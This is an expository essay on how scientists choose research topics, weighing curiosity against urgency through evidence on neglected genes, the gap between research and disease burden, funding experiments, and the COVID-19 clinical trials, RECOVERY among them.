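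In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which sometimes offers grants for work on particular subjects. He found that even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money. The scientists who pursued these grants also seemed to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

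How much money it takes to get scientists to change topics depends on more than how much they love their old ones. They may have to learn new methods, buy equipment and find new collaborators. They may also expect the pivot penalty, the measured fall in the impact of researchers' work as they move away from their earlier topics. Whatever the reason, a funder who discovers an urgent question can't assume the experts will move to it for a modest grant.

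### Why researchers ignore so many genes

Human genes are useful for studying how scientists choose topics, because nearly all the options are known. Researchers have published a lot about a few genes and hardly anything about most others. Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, combined data from 36 sources to find out why.

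A computer model used 430 physical, chemical and biological features of 12,948 genes, such as a gene's length and the amount of its protein in cells, to predict how many publications each one would have. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the genes was 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the rankings are unrelated, even though the model had no information about whether a gene mattered in any disease. With just 15 of the features, the correlation was still 0.61.

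Scientists had long suspected that all 15 factors affected how easy a gene was to study with traditional methods. For example, a protein that is abundant in many tissues is easier to work on. Tractability therefore explains a good part of the pattern, which is consistent with Hamming's advice to choose problems that one has a way to attack.

History explains much of the rest. The genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 made up 16% of the total but accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015. On average, each received about five times as much attention as a gene outside that group. When Stoeger and colleagues added the number of publications on related genes in other species, such as mice and flies, the correlation rose to 0.87. Human genes without such relatives received less attention.

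Researchers favour important genes to some extent. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to show signs of importance, such as a link to a human trait in genome-wide studies. But they received about thirteen times as much attention.

Funding followed the same pattern. Stoeger and colleagues could predict how the NIH divided its money between genes by using the genes' features and the dates when scientists first reported on related genes in other species. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.70 with actual funding. Adding 3,176 items about known links between genes and diseases raised this only to 0.73. Predictions from the disease information alone had a correlation of 0.43.

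Good predictions don't prove that these features caused the choices. A well-known gene may also be the sensible one to study, because earlier work has provided the tools and shown researchers what to look for. Stoeger and colleagues found that simply working on little-studied genes might not be very informative and could be risky for junior scientists. But many neglected genes show signs of importance and look suitable for experiments with newer methods. Habit or career risk is a more likely obstacle to studying those genes than biology.

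A follow-up study from 2024, *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, found that neglected genes often appear among the results of modern experiments, which can test thousands of genes at once. Researchers then return to familiar genes when they summarise and write up their findings, and later studies do the same. They may do this because a familiar gene is easier to explain to a reviewer, or because an experiment on an unfamiliar one would take longer, but not because nobody had detected the neglected genes.

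The findings are discouraging for special grants for exploratory work, one remedy that Currie mentions. Stoeger and colleagues looked at NIH grants for exploration, innovation and training scientists, including some that don't require preliminary results. All of them closely reproduced the imbalance in the wider literature, where 5% of genes account for half of the publications. Applicants still have to persuade the same reviewers and find a job afterwards.

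Stoeger and colleagues estimated that, at the recent rate of progress, scientists would need at least fifty years to study every gene sufficiently. This delay may not matter for many genes, but it does for any gene that could lead to a treatment.

### Does medical research follow disease?

Another way to test how researchers choose is to compare what they study with what makes people ill. Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Attention to Local Health Burden and the Global Disparity of Health Research*, examined whether researchers pay enough attention to conditions common among disadvantaged people. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden*, have since made a much larger comparison over time, using a language model to match 8.6 million articles from 1999 to 2021 with 16 categories of disease and checking the results against doctors'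 judgements.

They compared each category's share of research articles with its share of the world's disease burden, measured in years of life lost to illness, disability or early death. Cancers, neurological disorders and digestive diseases had a larger share of the research than of the burden. Heart disease, respiratory infections, and conditions affecting mothers and newborns had a smaller one.

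The overall mismatch between research and disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019, mainly because the burden changed. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the mismatch with the distribution of research fixed as it was in 1999, it fell by almost as much. When they kept the burden fixed and let the research change, it didn't fall at all. Suppose one disease receives 80% of research but causes 40% of the burden. If the burden of other diseases declines until the first disease makes up 60% of what remains, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20 without anyone changing topic. This is roughly what happened as infectious diseases declined.

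Schmallenbach and colleagues also compared the disease burden in each year with research up to ten years later, in case researchers were responding slowly, and still found no sign that research had adjusted. Basic research matched the burden no better or worse than applied and clinical research. There was also no difference between articles that acknowledged funding and articles that didn't, so it would be too simple to say that funders distort choices that scientists would otherwise make well.

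Schmallenbach and colleagues assume that research should be distributed across diseases in proportion to the burden each causes. This is the best distribution if returns are logarithmic and every disease is equally tractable, for the same reason that Ord would divide work between topics in proportion to their importance. But if one disease causes 10% of the burden and is twice as tractable as each of the others, it should receive about 18% of the research (0.2 ÷ 1.1), even though it would look over-researched if judged by burden alone.

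A mismatch can have other innocent causes. *State of the evidence*, a survey of clinical trials around the world, mentions that some conditions already have highly effective treatments and that nobody can predict breakthroughs. If doctors know how to prevent most deaths from a disease, the people still dying of it may need clinics more than research. The number of articles is also a crude measure of effort, since one large trial can cost as much as many small laboratory studies.

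Tractability probably doesn't explain everything. The diseases that got more than their share of research tended to be those that mostly affect North America, Europe and Oceania, and there is no obvious biological reason why the diseases of rich countries should be easier to understand. More likely, researchers and funders notice the illnesses around them, and drug companies expect to sell more treatments in those countries. Evans and colleagues add that surprising results about emergency care for African children with malaria and other infections suggest doctors know much less about treating poor populations than they had thought. Such gaps may well deserve more research than they get.

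The comparison also leaves out timing. A treatment that scientists start looking for today may take fifteen years to reach patients, so today's research should match the burden of disease expected then rather than this year's. Schmallenbach and colleagues accept that research has to prepare for future needs as well as present ones. Their simulations suggest that the mismatch will probably grow by a third over the next two decades unless researchers and funders make a deliberate effort to reduce it, and that it will grow faster if the United States withdraws public funding for international research.

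### What the pandemic changed

Scientists' choice of topics had barely shifted in twenty years, but it changed within months when COVID-19 arrived. In 2019, about 3% of the articles in Schmallenbach and colleagues' data concerned respiratory infections and tuberculosis. In 2020 and 2021, between 12% and 14% did. Over the same three years, these diseases' share of the disease burden rose from about 8% to 13% and then 16%.

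The pandemic was sudden and obviously urgent. Chronic disease in poorer countries rose slowly, and researchers never reached a point when they had to respond to it. If this difference is typical, academics can be quick to take up a question once it is obviously urgent, but not one whose deadline is distant or uncertain. If they wait until the deadline is obvious to everyone, it may be too late for research that takes ten years.

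During the pandemic, scientists seem to have switched to a new disease faster than they switched to new genes. *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns* (2020) looked at human genes that large experiments had linked to the disease, and found that researchers had mostly ignored those that weren't already popular before the pandemic. It was too early to know how important each gene was, and projects to study the neglected ones may already have been under way.

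### Do academic incentives already reward useful work?

Pierson considers the view that academia works like an effective market, in which useful projects bring more funding, publications and job offers. If so, researchers who pursue their careers will end up doing useful work without having to judge its value, because editors, grant reviewers and hiring committees will have done that for them.

Pierson replies that the market is full of failures. Some diseases receive far more money than equally severe ones. Journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect or that replicate earlier work. Funders don't always consider how large a problem is when awarding grants. She would like institutions to fix these failures, but thinks individuals can make up for some of them in the meantime.

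The evidence on genes and disease mostly supports her, although the market works a little. Important genes get more attention than unimportant ones, and scientists turned to COVID-19 when the world needed them to. But working on a promising gene that nobody has studied may be a career risk, whereas in an effective market researchers would hurry to do it.

Academics get especially little reward for good timing. A hiring committee can count a candidate's publications this year, but it usually can't tell whether an answer will arrive before somebody needs it in 2035. A paper that appears two years after the decision it was meant to inform may have lost most of its value, but its author loses very little, because the paper can still collect citations and help the author get tenure.

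Pierson also argues that researchers owe something to the public, who pay for much of their work. She adds that academics mostly come from advantaged backgrounds, so research based on their own interests will do too little for everyone else. These are good reasons to consider a project's effects, but Pierson accepts that judging those effects well is hard. She says that a decade before the pandemic, many scientists thought mRNA vaccines were a good idea, but not one of the most important projects of the time. She thinks people can still make the easier comparisons, such as between a disease that kills millions and one that causes mild symptoms in a few. They can do more good over a whole career without finding the best answer every time.

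Her proposal leaves plenty of room for curiosity, which may have large long-run benefits. She asks only that researchers think about a project's effects as rigorously as they carry it out. She suggests that they estimate how many people a problem affects and how badly, whether enough talented people are already working on it, and whether readers will be able to use the results. A student deciding between two projects could also ask when readers will need the results.

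## Does following curiosity pay off better in the long run?

Many scientists would resist Pierson's advice to estimate a project's effects before choosing it. They would follow their curiosity and trust that uses will emerge, because they think nobody can predict which discoveries will matter. If they are right, a researcher who chooses questions for their importance and urgency may do less good in the long run than one who follows curiosity alone.

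The three main arguments for this view come from the history of useful discoveries, how scientists coordinate their work, and experiments with search algorithms.

### Discoveries that nobody meant to be useful

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study, gave the best-known version of the historical argument in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (Flexner, 1939). He once asked George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful scientist in the world. Eastman chose Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was "practically negligible". James Clerk Maxwell had published the theory of electromagnetic waves in 1865, and Heinrich Hertz had detected them in 1887 and 1888. According to Flexner, neither man gave any thought to practical uses.

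Another of his examples is Paul Ehrlich, who neglected dissection as a medical student in Strasbourg and spent long hours staining tissue with dyes. When his professor asked what he was doing, Ehrlich said he was just trying things out, and the professor left him alone. Hospitals worldwide later used Ehrlich's stains to examine blood, and a fellow student used them to tell bacteria apart.

Flexner admits that complete freedom would protect some "harmless cranks" and waste some money. He thinks the successes easily outweigh this, since everything wasted in developing bacteriology is trivial compared with what people gained from it. He also thinks knowledge needs no such justification, and would like to abolish the word "use".

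Flexner's history is somewhat oversimplified. He says Michael Faraday, who discovered how to generate electric current with a magnet, was never interested in utility, but Faraday advised the authority in charge of English lighthouses for nearly thirty years. Flexner lists Louis Pasteur among the bacteriologists who succeeded because they weren't thinking about use, but soon afterwards describes him working on diseased grapevines and brewers' problems. His example from the rayon industry is a factory accident in which the water supply failed and the workmen noticed that the thread spun better without it.

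Flexner also dismisses Marconi as "inevitable", arguing that somebody else would have invented radio once the waves were known. This is close to Bostrom's way of valuing a discovery by how much sooner it arrives. But Hertz, one of Flexner's heroes, may have been nearly as inevitable, because Oliver Lodge was detecting electromagnetic waves along wires in England at about the same time. Maxwell, another of his heroes, would probably have been harder to replace.

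### What if the use comes centuries later?

A reader of Häggström's post on Bostrom gave two examples of mathematics that became useful long after its discovery. One was Fermat's little theorem, which Fermat stated in a 1640 letter. If p is prime and a isn't a multiple of p, then dividing a^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. For instance, if p is 7 and a is 2, then a^(p−1) is 2^6, or 64, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

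In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman used this kind of arithmetic to let strangers send each other secret messages. The receiver multiplies two primes, say 3 and 11, and publishes the result, 33, and a power, say 3. To send the number 4, anyone can calculate 4^3 = 64, divide by 33 and send the remainder, 31. The receiver raises 31 to a secret power, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4 again. Fermat's theorem guarantees this, because 3 × 7 is one more than 20, which is a multiple of both 3 − 1 and 11 − 1. To find the secret power, an eavesdropper would have to split the published number into its primes, which is easy for 33 but far harder for the very large numbers people use in practice.

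The other example was the Perron–Frobenius theorem. Google's PageRank method treats a web page as important if other important pages link to it. This definition is circular, so there might have been no consistent set of scores, or many. The theorem, which Oskar Perron proved in 1907 and Georg Frobenius extended in 1912, guarantees exactly one set if every page has at least a small chance of leading to every other. PageRank meets this condition by assuming that a reader sometimes jumps to a random page.

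These are the delays for both theorems and for two examples from physics:

| Discovery | Later use | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's little theorem, 1640 | Public-key encryption, 1977 | 337 years |
| Perron–Frobenius theorem, 1907–1912 | PageRank, 1998 | 86–91 years |
| Special relativity, 1905 | Atomic bomb, 1945 | 40 years |
| Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, 1865 | Marconi's radio, 1896 | 31 years |

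All four delays are far too long for someone who needs an answer within ten years. An idea from 2026 that took 31 years to find a use would find it in 2057, 19 years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. Some discoveries find a use much sooner. Wilhelm Röntgen announced X-rays at the end of 1895, and within weeks doctors were using them to look at broken bones. But nobody could have counted on this when Röntgen began.

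The delays also mean there was little hurry to prove the theorems, at least for these uses. If Fermat had never written his letter, mathematicians would still have had the result by 1736, when Leonhard Euler published a proof. That was 241 years before anyone used it for encryption. Encryption and PageRank were delayed by the lack of computers and of a web to search, rather than by a missing theorem.

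The reader saw the examples differently, arguing that it is misleading to ask what would have happened if one theorem had come later, because a theorem's usefulness depends on the other ideas it works with. If every number theorist had stopped work for a century, public-key encryption might well have come later too, but that doesn't give any one number theorist a reason to hurry.

The reader added that the most valuable step in both cases was asking an interesting new question, such as how to rank web pages, rather than answering one that somebody had already asked. If so, a mathematician who looks for uses of existing theorems may speed up the benefits more than one who proves another theorem. AI may shorten the wait for applications by matching old results to new problems, though by the time it can do that, it may also be able to prove a missing theorem on demand.

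### The jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, made a different argument in *The Republic of Science* (Polanyi, 1962). He was less concerned with whether scientists think about usefulness than with who decides what they work on.

Polanyi imagines a group of people who have to complete a large jigsaw puzzle as quickly as possible. The best method is for them to work on one puzzle in sight of each other, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can see what has become possible. Dividing the pieces equally among them would be hopeless, since few of the pieces in any one share would fit together, and giving everyone a full set would hardly be better. If one person directed all the others, the group would be no more effective than that person alone.

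Scientists adjust their work to each other's published results. Each looks for a problem hard enough to use their abilities fully but not so hard that the effort is wasted, and usually knows better than any official which problem that is. Nobody understands more than a small part of science, but scientists can judge the fields next to their own, and these overlapping judgements produce common standards.

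In 1945 a British government committee asked the Royal Society to help give the country a balanced range of research, and panels of scientists listed neglected subjects. Polanyi sat on the chemistry panel and thought its list vague and trivial. The panel recommended a strong school of analytical chemistry, but nobody ever told him about this at Manchester, where he was professor of physical chemistry. He thought universities should appoint the best scientist they could attract, whatever the subject. Manchester had done this with four successive professors of physics, who worked on spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays.

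He also thought it impossible to steer science towards useful results, because nobody can foresee them. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC discussion programme what technical uses the theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, though the first atomic bomb exploded a few months later.

This example is weaker than it seems. Physicists had known since 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible, and by January 1945 thousands of people were building one. Polanyi and Russell didn't know about the work because it was secret. Governments also got the bomb built by directing scientists towards a goal with a deadline. Polanyi accepts that scientists may willingly work on public tasks in an emergency, but says little about how they should recognise an emergency or whether they should prepare for one.

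The jigsaw is a better argument, but it assumes that all the pieces matter equally and that people need only the finished picture. Suppose ten helpers each fit one piece a minute into a 1,000-piece puzzle. They will finish in 100 minutes, but somebody needs to read a message in one 100-piece corner within 20. If the helpers spread themselves evenly, they will have fitted only 20 of the corner's pieces by then. If they know about the message and can all work there without getting in each other's way, they can finish the corner in ten minutes.

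For this to work, the helpers only need to hear about the deadline. They can then decide for themselves which piece to try. Polanyi's argument is therefore a good argument against central planning, but not against researchers considering urgency when they choose for themselves. Häggström made a similar distinction when a reader seemed to think that Bostrom wanted to steer other people's research, replying that he thinks one orchestra plays better music than a popular Swedish dance band, but doesn't want to stop anyone listening to the band.

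Watching one another can also lead scientists to crowd into the same topics. Biologists can see which human genes others study, and Stoeger and colleagues found that they mostly keep studying the same ones. Polanyi heard the objection that his policy would lead to too much work on fashionable subjects, but he had no real answer to it.

### When aiming at the goal leads to a dead end

The third argument is that trying to get steadily closer to an ambitious goal can stop people from reaching it. A woven finger trap, for example, tightens when you pull your fingers apart, so you have to push them together, apparently the wrong way, to get free.

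Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with simulated robots in a maze. A small neural network controlled each robot. The computer tried out a population of 250 networks, kept the ones that scored best, made slightly altered copies of them and repeated the process, for up to 250,000 trials in each run. The experiment compared three ways of scoring:

- Under objective search, a robot scored better the closer it finished to the goal in a straight line.
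- Under novelty search, it scored better the further it finished from places where other robots had ended up. The score was the average distance to the 15 nearest of those places, and took no account of the goal.
- Under random selection, the scores were random.

In the harder maze, several dead ends ran towards the goal, so a robot had to move away from it before it could get there. Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the outer walls from this maze, which let robots wander off into empty space. The table gives the number of runs in which a robot reached the goal:

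| | Novelty search | Objective search | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard maze | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the hard maze, objective search, which aims at the goal, worked no better than chance. In the medium maze, both methods always succeeded, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and objective search about 56,000. In another experiment, two-legged robots had 15 seconds to walk as far as they could. Novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for objective search, although novelty search did not reward distance itself.

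These results matter for urgent questions because novelty search was faster as well as more reliable. If a problem has many misleading dead ends, a researcher with a deadline may do better to explore for a while than to go straight for the answer, because judging each step by whether it brings a solution visibly closer may rule out the steps they need.

But testing a research idea takes far more work than testing a simulated robot in a maze. Novelty search needed about 35,000 trials on average to solve the hard maze. If each trial were a year of someone's work, a thousand researchers would need 35 years.

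The objective was also crude. Someone who could see the walls would measure the distance along the corridors, and reducing that distance would lead to the goal. Unlike the algorithm, researchers can often tell that an approach has reached a dead end and change how they measure progress. This is harder in a new field, where nobody knows what the obstacles are.

The maze without outer walls is probably the best comparison with research as a whole, because research also offers endless new things to explore, most of which lead nowhere useful. Novelty search did badly in that maze, where robots could score well on novelty just by wandering off. This suggests choosing an important area first and then exploring freely inside it. It doesn't favour aiming directly at the goal, since objective search did no better.

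Lehman and Stanley themselves don't claim that novelty search is better in general. They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then using an objective to improve that solution. Their result is also hard to use in defense of how academics now choose topics, because novelty search rewards trying something new, whereas universities, as Currie argues, often reward staying close to what colleagues already believe.

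### Do free scientists do better work?

Stories and simulations can't settle how much freedom real scientists should have. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) notes that few studies have compared ways of funding science, and that the complexity of science makes it hard to test what causes what. But there are two good studies from the life sciences.

The first study, *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder in the United States. It funds people rather than projects, tolerates early failure, and lets its investigators change direction. The NIH usually pays for projects that scientists describe in advance, and is less likely to renew a grant if the project fails.

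The economists compared how the work of two groups changed: 73 investigators whom the institute appointed in the 1990s, and nearly 400 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers and mostly depended on NIH funding. They gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier records resembled the investigators'. The comparison suggests that the investigators published 39% more articles than they would have without the appointment, and 96% more articles that ranked among the most cited 1%. They also published 35% more flops, meaning articles that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. Their topics changed more than the prizewinners' did.

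We would expect more hits and more flops if freedom encourages people to take risks. But the investigators also got prestige and generous, stable funding, so freedom may not be the only cause. They were already outstanding scientists, and the same terms might help an average one less. The study also relies on citations, which don't measure whether anyone used the results outside science.

Most importantly, researchers who are free to choose their topics may still care whether their work is useful. An investigator could use five years of secure funding to work on an urgent question that the NIH thought too risky. The study is good evidence for secure, long-term funding, which helps both researchers who follow their curiosity and those who care about urgency.

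The second study, Li, Azoulay and Sampat's *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research* (2017), measures practical use more directly. It covers 365,380 grants, almost all those the NIH made between 1980 and 2007. Only 8.4% led directly to a patent, but 31% produced research that private companies' patents later cited. Most of the practical effect therefore came through other people, as Flexner would have predicted.

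To separate basic research from applied research, Li and colleagues checked whether each grant's summary mentioned a disease. Patents later cited work from 35% of the grants that did and 30% of those that didn't. The rate was almost the same for research that involved patients and research that didn't, and for projects that the NIH had asked for and projects that scientists had proposed themselves. When they counted only patents on approved drugs, the grants that mentioned no disease eventually did about as well as the others, though they may have taken longer.

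These figures suggest that basic research is not a luxury, but Li and colleagues found little evidence that it is much more useful than applied research. If basic research does take longer to lead to a drug, it is a worse choice when patients need a treatment within ten years, even if it is just as good over thirty.

Patents are an imperfect measure. Companies cite articles partly for legal reasons, and the study misses research that influenced a patent only through later articles. The study also didn't measure curiosity. A biologist who studies yeast with money from a health agency may well have cancer in mind, even if the summary doesn't mention it. That biologist has also had to persuade reviewers that the work is worthwhile, so the data include hardly any scientists who are simply left alone, as Flexner thought they should be.

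### Remembering the successes

The NIH study has a great advantage over Flexner's stories because it includes the grants that led nowhere. Flexner starts with radio and blood tests and traces them back to curious scientists. He doesn't count the equally curious scientists whose work nobody ever used.

Suppose universities carry out 100,000 projects out of curiosity and 10,000 aimed at a practical use. If one in 1,000 of the curiosity-driven projects and one in 200 of the practical ones turn out to be very useful, there will be 100 success stories from curiosity and 50 from practical research. Two thirds of the success stories will come from curiosity, even though a practical project was five times as likely to succeed.

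Flexner could reply that the successes of curiosity are larger. If each is worth ten times as much as a practical success, the average curiosity-driven project is worth twice as much as the average practical one, despite its lower chance of success. This may be true, since electricity and bacteriology changed the world so much that they could outweigh many failures. But it is a claim about averages, so examples of successes alone cannot establish it.

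The average is also the wrong figure for someone choosing what to do next. As Bostrom's footnote implies, if one mathematician moves to an urgent problem, thousands of others will still carry on the existing work. Flexner and Polanyi were mainly defending institutions that let scientists choose freely, and a university can be right to leave its researchers alone even if some of them would do more good on a different question.

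Still, one reason to want many people to follow their curiosity is that forecasts of what will be useful are often wrong, and people who ignore them will sometimes be working on what the forecasters missed. The reader who gave the example of Fermat's theorem suspected in 2014 that any great advance in AI wouldn't come from a deliberate push. That was mostly wrong, because companies have since spent enormous sums pursuing such advances. But they trained their early systems on chips that engineers had designed for video games.

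### Pasteur's way of choosing problems

Much of the argument assumes that researchers have to choose between understanding and use. The political scientist Donald Stokes rejected this in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He treated the wish to understand something fundamental and the wish to be useful as separate questions, which gives four combinations:

| | No particular use in mind | A use in mind |
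|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Niels Bohr's work on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur's work on microbes |
| Doesn't seek it | A careful guide to the birds of a region | Thomas Edison's work on electric lighting |

Pasteur helped brewers and winemakers, and learned from their problems how microbes cause fermentation and decay. Flexner praised him for developing far-reaching theories from practical difficulties. The NIH study also fits Stokes's view, since a grant's usefulness had little to do with whether it looked basic or applied.

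Some funders look for such projects. The Institute for Social Research's *Breakthroughs in science* describes how DARPA, the American military's research agency, supports work that both advances fundamental knowledge and meets an important societal need. The institute is studying whether this and other ways of funding research lead to more disruptive science.

Stokes's grid doesn't include when an answer is needed, but a researcher can easily add this by asking which important problems need an answer soon, then choosing the one that seems most interesting to understand. The researcher gives up some freedom but keeps much of the interest that makes people productive.

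Choosing a topic by urgency works best when earlier researchers have already done the slow part. Frederick Banting and Charles Best began trying to extract insulin in May 1921, and doctors injected the first patient in January 1922. They could work this quickly because others had spent decades finding out what the pancreas does. Flexner says that Banting's generation realised how much "useless" knowledge had piled up, and that it was time to start asking practical questions.

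Ehrlich did both kinds of work. More than thirty years after his professor let him experiment freely with dyes, he set out to find a cure for syphilis, and his laboratory tested hundreds of compounds until one worked in 1909.

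## Can a sense of urgency lead researchers astray?

Choosing questions by urgency helps only if people can tell which questions are urgent. A question can seem urgent because it has a deadline or is getting a burst of public attention, even if the world would lose little by waiting to answer it.

Conference deadlines often make research seem more urgent than it is. A researcher may put aside all other work to submit a paper within three weeks, even though another conference will consider it in six months and nobody needs the result before then. Missing the deadline might hurt the researcher's career, but it wouldn't make the result less valuable.

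Meeting a real deadline sometimes makes little difference. If a parliament votes next month but every member has already decided how to vote, a study published before the vote will have no more effect than one published after it.

Public attention is harder to judge because it sometimes creates real urgency. Politicians' willingness to change a law after a disaster may last only a few months, and good research is far more useful to them during that time. Researchers can check whether the urgency is real by naming the people who would use the research and asking what they would do differently if it came a year late.

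### The attraction of a short deadline

There is some evidence that people like urgent tasks even when the deadline gives them no reason to hurry. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) ran five experiments in which people chose between a better-paid task and a worse-paid one. People were more likely to choose the worse-paid task when the window for completing it was short.

It often makes sense to do an urgent task first, because it may be easier, its reward may be more certain, or there may be time to do the important task afterwards. Zhu and colleagues designed the experiments to rule out these reasons, so the people who chose the worse-paid task earned less. The effect was stronger among people who thought of themselves as busy, and weaker when the researchers drew attention to the payoffs while people were choosing.

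TD Magazine's *Word Wiz* (2018) reported that most people choose the urgent but less important task. The experiments support a weaker claim, that people choose the less important task more often when the window for doing it is short.

Independent replications of the mere urgency effect are hard to find. Zwaan, Nosek and Errington, with many colleagues, tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, published between 2009 and 2018, and succeeded for about half. That is a reason to be cautious about this effect. Choosing a short task for a small reward is also very different from choosing a research project that will take years. Still, a researcher loses little by writing down what each project would achieve before looking at the deadlines.

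### Hundreds of trials and few answers

COVID-19 was a real emergency, and within 100 days researchers had planned almost 700 clinical trials with almost 400,000 participants, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. Most of these trials had little chance of showing which treatments worked.

The National Academies' *Envisioning a Transformed Clinical Trials Enterprise for 2030* (2022) describes a 2021 assessment of the trials by Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock of the US Food and Drug Administration. They found that researchers in the United States had started more than 500 small trials of treatments. Only about 5% of the trial arms (groups of patients who receive the same treatment) had enough patients to produce results that regulators or the writers of medical guidelines could use. PharmTech (2021) gives a slightly different version of Woodcock's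 figure, in which 5% of more than 400 trials worldwide were both randomised and large enough. A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so that the groups are alike in other ways.

Small size was probably a bigger problem for early COVID-19 trials than lack of randomisation. Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022) found in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?* that 85% of the 500 trials they examined, all begun in the first half of 2020, were randomised. But *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations* found that randomised trials planned a median of only 134 patients per treatment arm. If 20% of untreated patients die, a trial needs 906 patients in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a treatment that cuts deaths by a quarter.

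Many trials also tested the same drugs. By June 2020, 132 of 562 randomised Covid-19 trials were testing chloroquine or closely related malaria drugs, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. Suppose these drugs do nothing, and each trial has the conventional 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. If researchers complete all 132 trials, about three will seem to show a benefit. Doctors who hear only about those three may give the drugs to all their patients.

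### What RECOVERY did differently

In Britain, a much larger trial called RECOVERY enrolled its first patients on 19 March 2020. Researchers at the University of Oxford led it, and 176 hospitals took part. At first it compared four existing drugs with usual care.

Martin Landray, one of the trial's leaders, told a National Academies workshop that the organisers made taking part as easy as they could for hospital staff, who had little time. They simplified enrolment and consent, asked for one short online form about each patient's progress, and took other information from existing health records. The main question was whether patients survived. More than 10,000 people joined within eight weeks.

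The drugs also shared a comparison group. Four separate trials, each with 1,000 treated and 1,000 untreated patients, would need 8,000 people, whereas a single trial with 1,000 patients on each drug and a shared group of 1,000 untreated patients would need 5,000.

One of the four drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that many doctors thought COVID-19 patients shouldn't receive. The trial's leaders announced at lunchtime on 16 June that it saved lives. Landray said that by teatime it was national policy to give it to hospital patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. The final results appeared in *Dexamethasone in hospitalized patients with covid-19* (2020), by the RECOVERY Collaborative Group:

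| Patients' condition when they joined | Died within 28 days with dexamethasone | Died within 28 days with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Receiving neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Treating about eight patients on ventilators therefore prevented one death. Among patients who needed neither oxygen nor a ventilator, the death rate was higher with dexamethasone, though the difference could have been due to chance. The trial found no meaningful benefit from the other three drugs, including hydroxychloroquine, which doctors in many countries were already using.

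A small trial could easily have missed the benefit of dexamethasone. With 134 patients in each arm and the same overall death rates, we would expect about 31 deaths with the drug and 34 without it. But chance typically shifts the difference by about seven deaths in either direction, so roughly three in ten such trials would have had more deaths among patients given the drug.

### Why coordination matters more in a hurry

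Small trials can still be useful if researchers plan them together. Seven trials with 134 patients in each arm have a total of 938 per arm, more than the 906 a single trial would need. Researchers can combine the results if the trials test the same treatment on similar patients and measure the same outcome.

Early COVID-19 trials often overlapped so much that together they covered few questions, yet their differences made the results hard to combine. Hutchinson and colleagues found that only 4% of the trials they checked matched an earlier one in every respect they considered. Another 14% differed only in the main outcome, sometimes trivially, such as by measuring the time until death rather than the share of patients who died. When they ignored outcomes and comparison groups, 82% resembled an earlier trial.

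Polanyi thought scientists could coordinate by watching what others were doing. Public registries let researchers see which drugs others planned to test, but they still tested chloroquine over a hundred times. They may have had too little time to adjust, since so many trials began at once. Their incentives also did little to encourage coordination. Chris Austin, who led a US centre for turning research into treatments, told the National Academies workshop that academic culture has long rewarded individual ingenuity over collaboration.

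When there is no hurry, researchers can organise a large trial after several small ones have failed to settle a question. In an emergency, people die in the meantime, and the small trials may also hinder the large one. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022) says that by the time larger, well-designed trials were starting, smaller ones had generally used up many of the available patients and staff. A weak trial can therefore do harm even if nobody believes its results.

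RECOVERY could have been faster too. Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues (2025) report in *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* that it enrolled only about 15% of eligible patients. They cite an estimate that enrolling 50% would have produced the dexamethasone result on 9 April instead of 16 June and saved at least 2,620 lives. That date seems too early, because RECOVERY counted deaths over 28 days and the first patients had joined only 21 days before. But results in early May would still have come about 40 days sooner than they did. Gkekas and colleagues calculate that two research nurses in each hospital could have recruited patients at the faster rate, and that this would have been well worth the cost.

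A shared plan doesn't guarantee success. BioCentury's *Mastering master protocols* looked at 16 trials that tested treatments under a common set of rules, and found that RECOVERY and another trial, REMAP-CAP, were exceptions in how much they achieved. RECOVERY benefited from a national health service whose hospitals could all join. If a few large trials test the wrong drugs, they can also waste the participation of more patients than a small trial would. That risk is a reason to test several promising treatments, as RECOVERY did, and to leave some room for other approaches.

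### When is a rough answer good enough?

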